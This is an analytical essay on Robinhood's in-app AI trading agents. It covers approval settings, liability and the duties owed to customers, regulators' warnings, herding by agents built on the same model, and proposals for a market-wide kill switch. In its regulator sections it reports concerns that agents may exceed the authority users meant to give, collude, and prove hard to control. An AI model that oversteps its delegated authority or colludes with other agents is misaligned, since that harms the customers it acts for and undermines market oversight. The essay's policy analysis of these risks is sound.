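On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents that run inside its own app, so customers no longer need technical knowledge. According to Roberts (2026), customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models and can limit how much the agent trades at a time. The app asks for approval before each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Finder notes that Robinhood added options and crypto before it had finished rolling out trade approvals. Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight.

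### From an instruction to a trade

One of Robinhood's sample instructions for an agent is to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Suppose an investor deposits $2,000 and types this instruction. The table shows how the agent might proceed, based on the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*.

| Step | What happens | What the customer can still judge |
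|---|---|---|
| Instruction | She states a goal | The goal, the amount and any limits she thinks to add |
| Selection | The agent reads the news and picks companies | The reasons for each pick, if she asks before it goes on |
| Checks | It looks up prices and the cash available | Very little, since these are facts |
| Simulation | It tests each order and receives any warnings | The details of the order, if the agent shows them to her |
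| Order | It submits the order | Whether to approve, if approvals are on |
| Execution | Robinhood completes the trade and notifies her | Whether to sell again |

When a customer asks for little-known companies, the agent makes the most important choice by selecting them. If approvals are on, she later sees an order for, say, $200 of stock in a company that makes cooling valves. She probably has no opinion of the company, and to form one she would have to repeat the agent's research, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Her approval could easily be a case of decision substitution.

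The notification gives her even less control, because it arrives after the trade. She can cancel an order that is still pending, but an order for a popular share usually goes through within seconds.

In another sample instruction, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. She has chosen the share, the amount and the trigger, and the agent only has to watch the price. Both customers use the same product under the same terms, although the second has made most of the decision herself.

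### How many people use it

By 29 September, over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents. Robinhood had 28.7 million customers with funded accounts in the third quarter, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*, so about one in 190 had opened an agent account.

Robinhood also announced that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is roughly 200 uses a day per account. Looking up a price counts as a use, although Roberts described the uses as transactions. An agent that checks one price every minute of the 6½-hour US trading day uses a tool 390 times without buying anything.

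Robinhood does not appear to have published data on how these accounts have performed, how often agents misread instructions or how many customers turn approvals off. Those figures would matter because some users of the Indian portfolio optimiser traded more without earning better returns.

### Who owes the customer a duty

Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", and warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and that it likens acting on an agent's suggestions to acting on something from the internet or a friend. He considers it unclear who would be liable if an agent's trades went wrong.

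For outside agents, Robinhood's position is fairly convincing. Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker recommends something, and here the broker receives an order from software the customer chose. A broker that only carries out orders does not normally have to ask whether they suit the customer.

The argument is weaker for the agents in Robinhood's own app, because Robinhood chooses the models, supplies their tools and data, and hosts the conversation. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which it wrote for employees testing the product before release, attributes the agent's output to the outside model and leaves the user to decide whether a strategy is suitable. The terms for ordinary customers may differ.

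A disclaimer like this cannot settle the matter, because US securities law voids agreements to waive the duties it imposes. If a regulator or court treated the agent's picks as Robinhood's recommendations, Regulation Best Interest would apply whatever the customer had signed. If it decided that Robinhood was managing the account through the agent, Robinhood could face the stricter fiduciary duty that registered advisers owe. The SEC said in 2019 that unlimited discretion over a customer's account goes beyond the incidental advice brokers can give without registering as advisers.

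The company that built the model could also count as an investment adviser. US law generally treats someone as an adviser if they are in the business of advising others about securities and get paid for it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general tools and charge by the amount of text processed, whatever the subject. This makes them unlike a conventional adviser, but that argument is weaker when a broker offers their models specifically for trading.

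Robinhood already offers a managed portfolio service, Robinhood Strategies, through a registered investment adviser that owes clients the same duties as other US robo-advisers. Suppose two customers each have $20,000 for a house deposit they plan to make in three years. One joins Robinhood Strategies, and the other tells an agent to "grow my savings". They could end up with identical portfolios, but only the first customer has a firm that must consider whether the portfolio suits her.

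Holding the customer with the 2% rule responsible seems acceptable, because she chose the share and would have been responsible if she had bought it by hand. The customer who only set a goal has received something close to portfolio management. Making her responsible for every choice is hard to defend when she was never in a position to make them.

Records could resolve some disputes. Robinhood says its support team can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. If she asked for $200 of Ford shares and the agent bought $2,000, the mistake is obvious. If she asked it to grow her savings and it bought a stock that then halved in value, the records may show only that it followed her instruction.

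### What US regulators have said

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report (published in December 2025) that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and take so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where a person should be involved, track what agents do and restrict their behaviour.

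The report creates no new obligations, and it mainly concerns agents that brokers use in their own business. A broker that follows its suggestions would restrict its own agents, but might still accept orders from a customer's agent without knowing how that agent works. British regulation is somewhat stricter about the role of agent providers, since the FCA has warned technology companies that they may need authorisation if their agents provide regulated services.

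The SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive data analytics would have been more directly relevant, because it would have applied to an in-app agent that encouraged trading for the firm's benefit. Robinhood earned $867 million from transactions in the third quarter of 2026, about 61% of its $1.42 billion in net revenue, so it usually gains when customers trade more. There is no public evidence that its agents encourage trading to benefit the firm. Without the proposal, a regulator objecting to such an agent would first have to show that the agent's suggestions were recommendations, or that Robinhood was acting as an adviser.

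### Whether setting limits is a decision

Defenders of trading agents can argue that the customer exercises her judgement in advance, by setting rules for the agent. She may think more clearly then than when she is watching prices fall. If she has told the agent to keep 60% in shares, it will buy more after a crash, when she might have sold in a panic. The Indian optimiser reduced the disposition effect among its users, which suggests that software can help with this sort of mistake.

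The separate account also limits losses in a way anyone can understand. If the investor deposits $2,000 and the agent buys shares without borrowing, she cannot lose more than $2,000. She can decide whether she can afford that loss without predicting what the agent will do. If the agent borrows, however, she can lose more than she deposited, as the employee agreement warns.

Other limits are harder to judge in advance. Take the instruction to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% in a day, and suppose it falls by exactly 2% on 20 trading days in a row. The agent spends $2,000. After the last purchase, the shares are worth

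100 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁹) = 100 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $1,662

She has lost $338, or 17%. She chose every number in the rule, but may not have realised that it would put the most money into the worst-performing share. A total limit of $500 would have stopped the agent after five purchases. A customer who writes "rebalance toward the strongest opportunities" has even less idea what she is agreeing to than one who sets a simple rule like this.

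Approvals are supposed to fill this gap by letting the customer judge each trade. Because they are on by default, many customers will probably keep them, just as inexperienced users of a robo-adviser tended to keep its default allocation. But approvals become a burden if the agent trades often. The employee agreement allowed scheduled tasks to run as often as every minute, or 390 times in a trading day. If the agent proposed a trade one time in ten, the customer would receive 39 requests. At half a minute each, they would take about 20 minutes a day and repeatedly interrupt her.

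A customer could approve the AI's requests without reading them, which would be decision substitution, or turn approvals off, in which case she would at least be openly delegating the decisions. People in Yonder's British survey were more willing to use an AI that asked permission before each action than one that acted alone, but this does not show how long they would keep reading the requests.

According to the employee agreement, users who turn approvals off may miss prices and disclosures they would normally see before a trade. Pausing the agent does not cancel orders it has already submitted.

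Robinhood could find out which customers still judge trades for themselves before approving them. Its logs should show how long people take to approve a trade and how often they reject one. With customers' prior consent, it could also send them mock orders that exceed limits they have set. If most customers approve these orders, approvals offer little protection, and a few simple limits would probably serve customers better.

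### When many agents share a model

A customer can supervise her own agent carefully and still lose money because thousands of other agents make the same trade. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold $10,000 of a company's shares, and each has a 10% chance of treating a news story as a reason to sell. If the agents judge the story independently, about 100 will sell, for a total of $1 million. The total will almost never exceed $1.5 million.

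Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model and interpret the story in the same way. There is a 90% chance that none of them sells and a 10% chance that they all do, for a total of $10 million. Average sales are still $1 million. If buyers will take only $2 million of shares near the current price, they can absorb the independent agents' sales, but the price drops sharply when the identical agents all sell. The fall may then trigger sales by agents that had ignored the story.

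Using several models only partly reduces the risk of agents selling together. If four models run 250 agents each, and each model's decision is independent, the chance that all 1,000 agents sell at once is 1 in 10,000. However, there is a 34% chance that at least one model's agents sell, which would put at least $2.5 million of shares up for sale.

Customers' instructions also affect whether agents make the same trades. An agent told to buy after every 2% fall would buy while the others sold. But popular instructions can concentrate trades. If 1,500 customers asked for little-known AI suppliers and the same model put $1,000 of each customer's money into the same small company, they would buy $1.5 million of its shares. That amount would be trivial for Apple's shares but could move the price of a rarely traded stock.

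Quantitative funds had a similar problem in August 2007. Many held some shares and bet against others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would not affect them much. Between 7 and 9 August, a number of these funds suffered exceptional losses. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who studied the episode, thought that at least one large fund had probably closed its positions quickly. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. The losses led some of these funds to close their positions too, which made the losses worse. Prices rebounded strongly on 10 August, too late to help funds that had already closed their positions.

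Khandani and Lo had to infer this from prices, because the funds kept their positions secret. If they were right, the funds got into trouble without sharing software, because each had studied similar data and independently reached a similar strategy. Agents that run on the same model start with even more in common.

### How alike AI traders are

Evidence from simulated markets is mixed on whether this similarity is dangerous. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compared AI traders with people in experimental markets. The AI traders' strategies varied less and relied more on the asset's fundamental value, and they did not produce the large price bubbles that people create. More AI trading could therefore make some markets calmer.

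*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike in ways that failed to correct mispricing. Their shared reasoning helped prices reflect the available information when it was accurate, but their similarity did harm when they all received the same false information.

The two findings are compatible. Traders who agree on what a share is worth are less likely to create a bubble, as long as they are right. If a convincing fake announcement misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the rest, and few will be left to trade against the mistake. But these were simulations. Agents at Robinhood follow instructions from customers with different aims, and they trade alongside people and conventional software. The experiments show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how large the effect would be in a real market.

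### The Bank of England and the case for a kill switch

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* on 30 June that agents responding to the same triggers in similar ways could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or "kill switches", which could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as something to explore and did not announce a policy.

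Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. A market-wide halt would give people time to judge the situation as a whole, even if no one could have examined each order.

In September, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch amid wider concern about AI and financial stability (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). On 12 November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. Hall thought trading agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, which is other traders' willingness to buy and sell when somebody needs to.

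The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee still thought agents had limited use in systemically important financial functions. In the Bank and FCA's survey, 46% of firms that answered in full had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

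US stock exchanges already have a circuit breaker that pauses all trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be more precise, but it would require knowing which orders came from agents. Robinhood can identify these orders because they come from dedicated accounts. A broker whose customers run agents through their ordinary accounts may not be able to.

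Stopping the agents could also make a fall worse. Suppose people want to sell $4 million of a company's shares and buy $1 million, while agents want to buy $3 million, so purchases match sales. If the authorities switch off the agents, $3 million of sales have no buyer. A regulator would need to know whether agents were causing the fall or slowing it by buying, and might have only minutes to find out.

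Earlier tests could provide some of that knowledge. In June, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The work, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), is still under way. Breeden hopes it will show which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and whether safeguards such as a trading halt would help.
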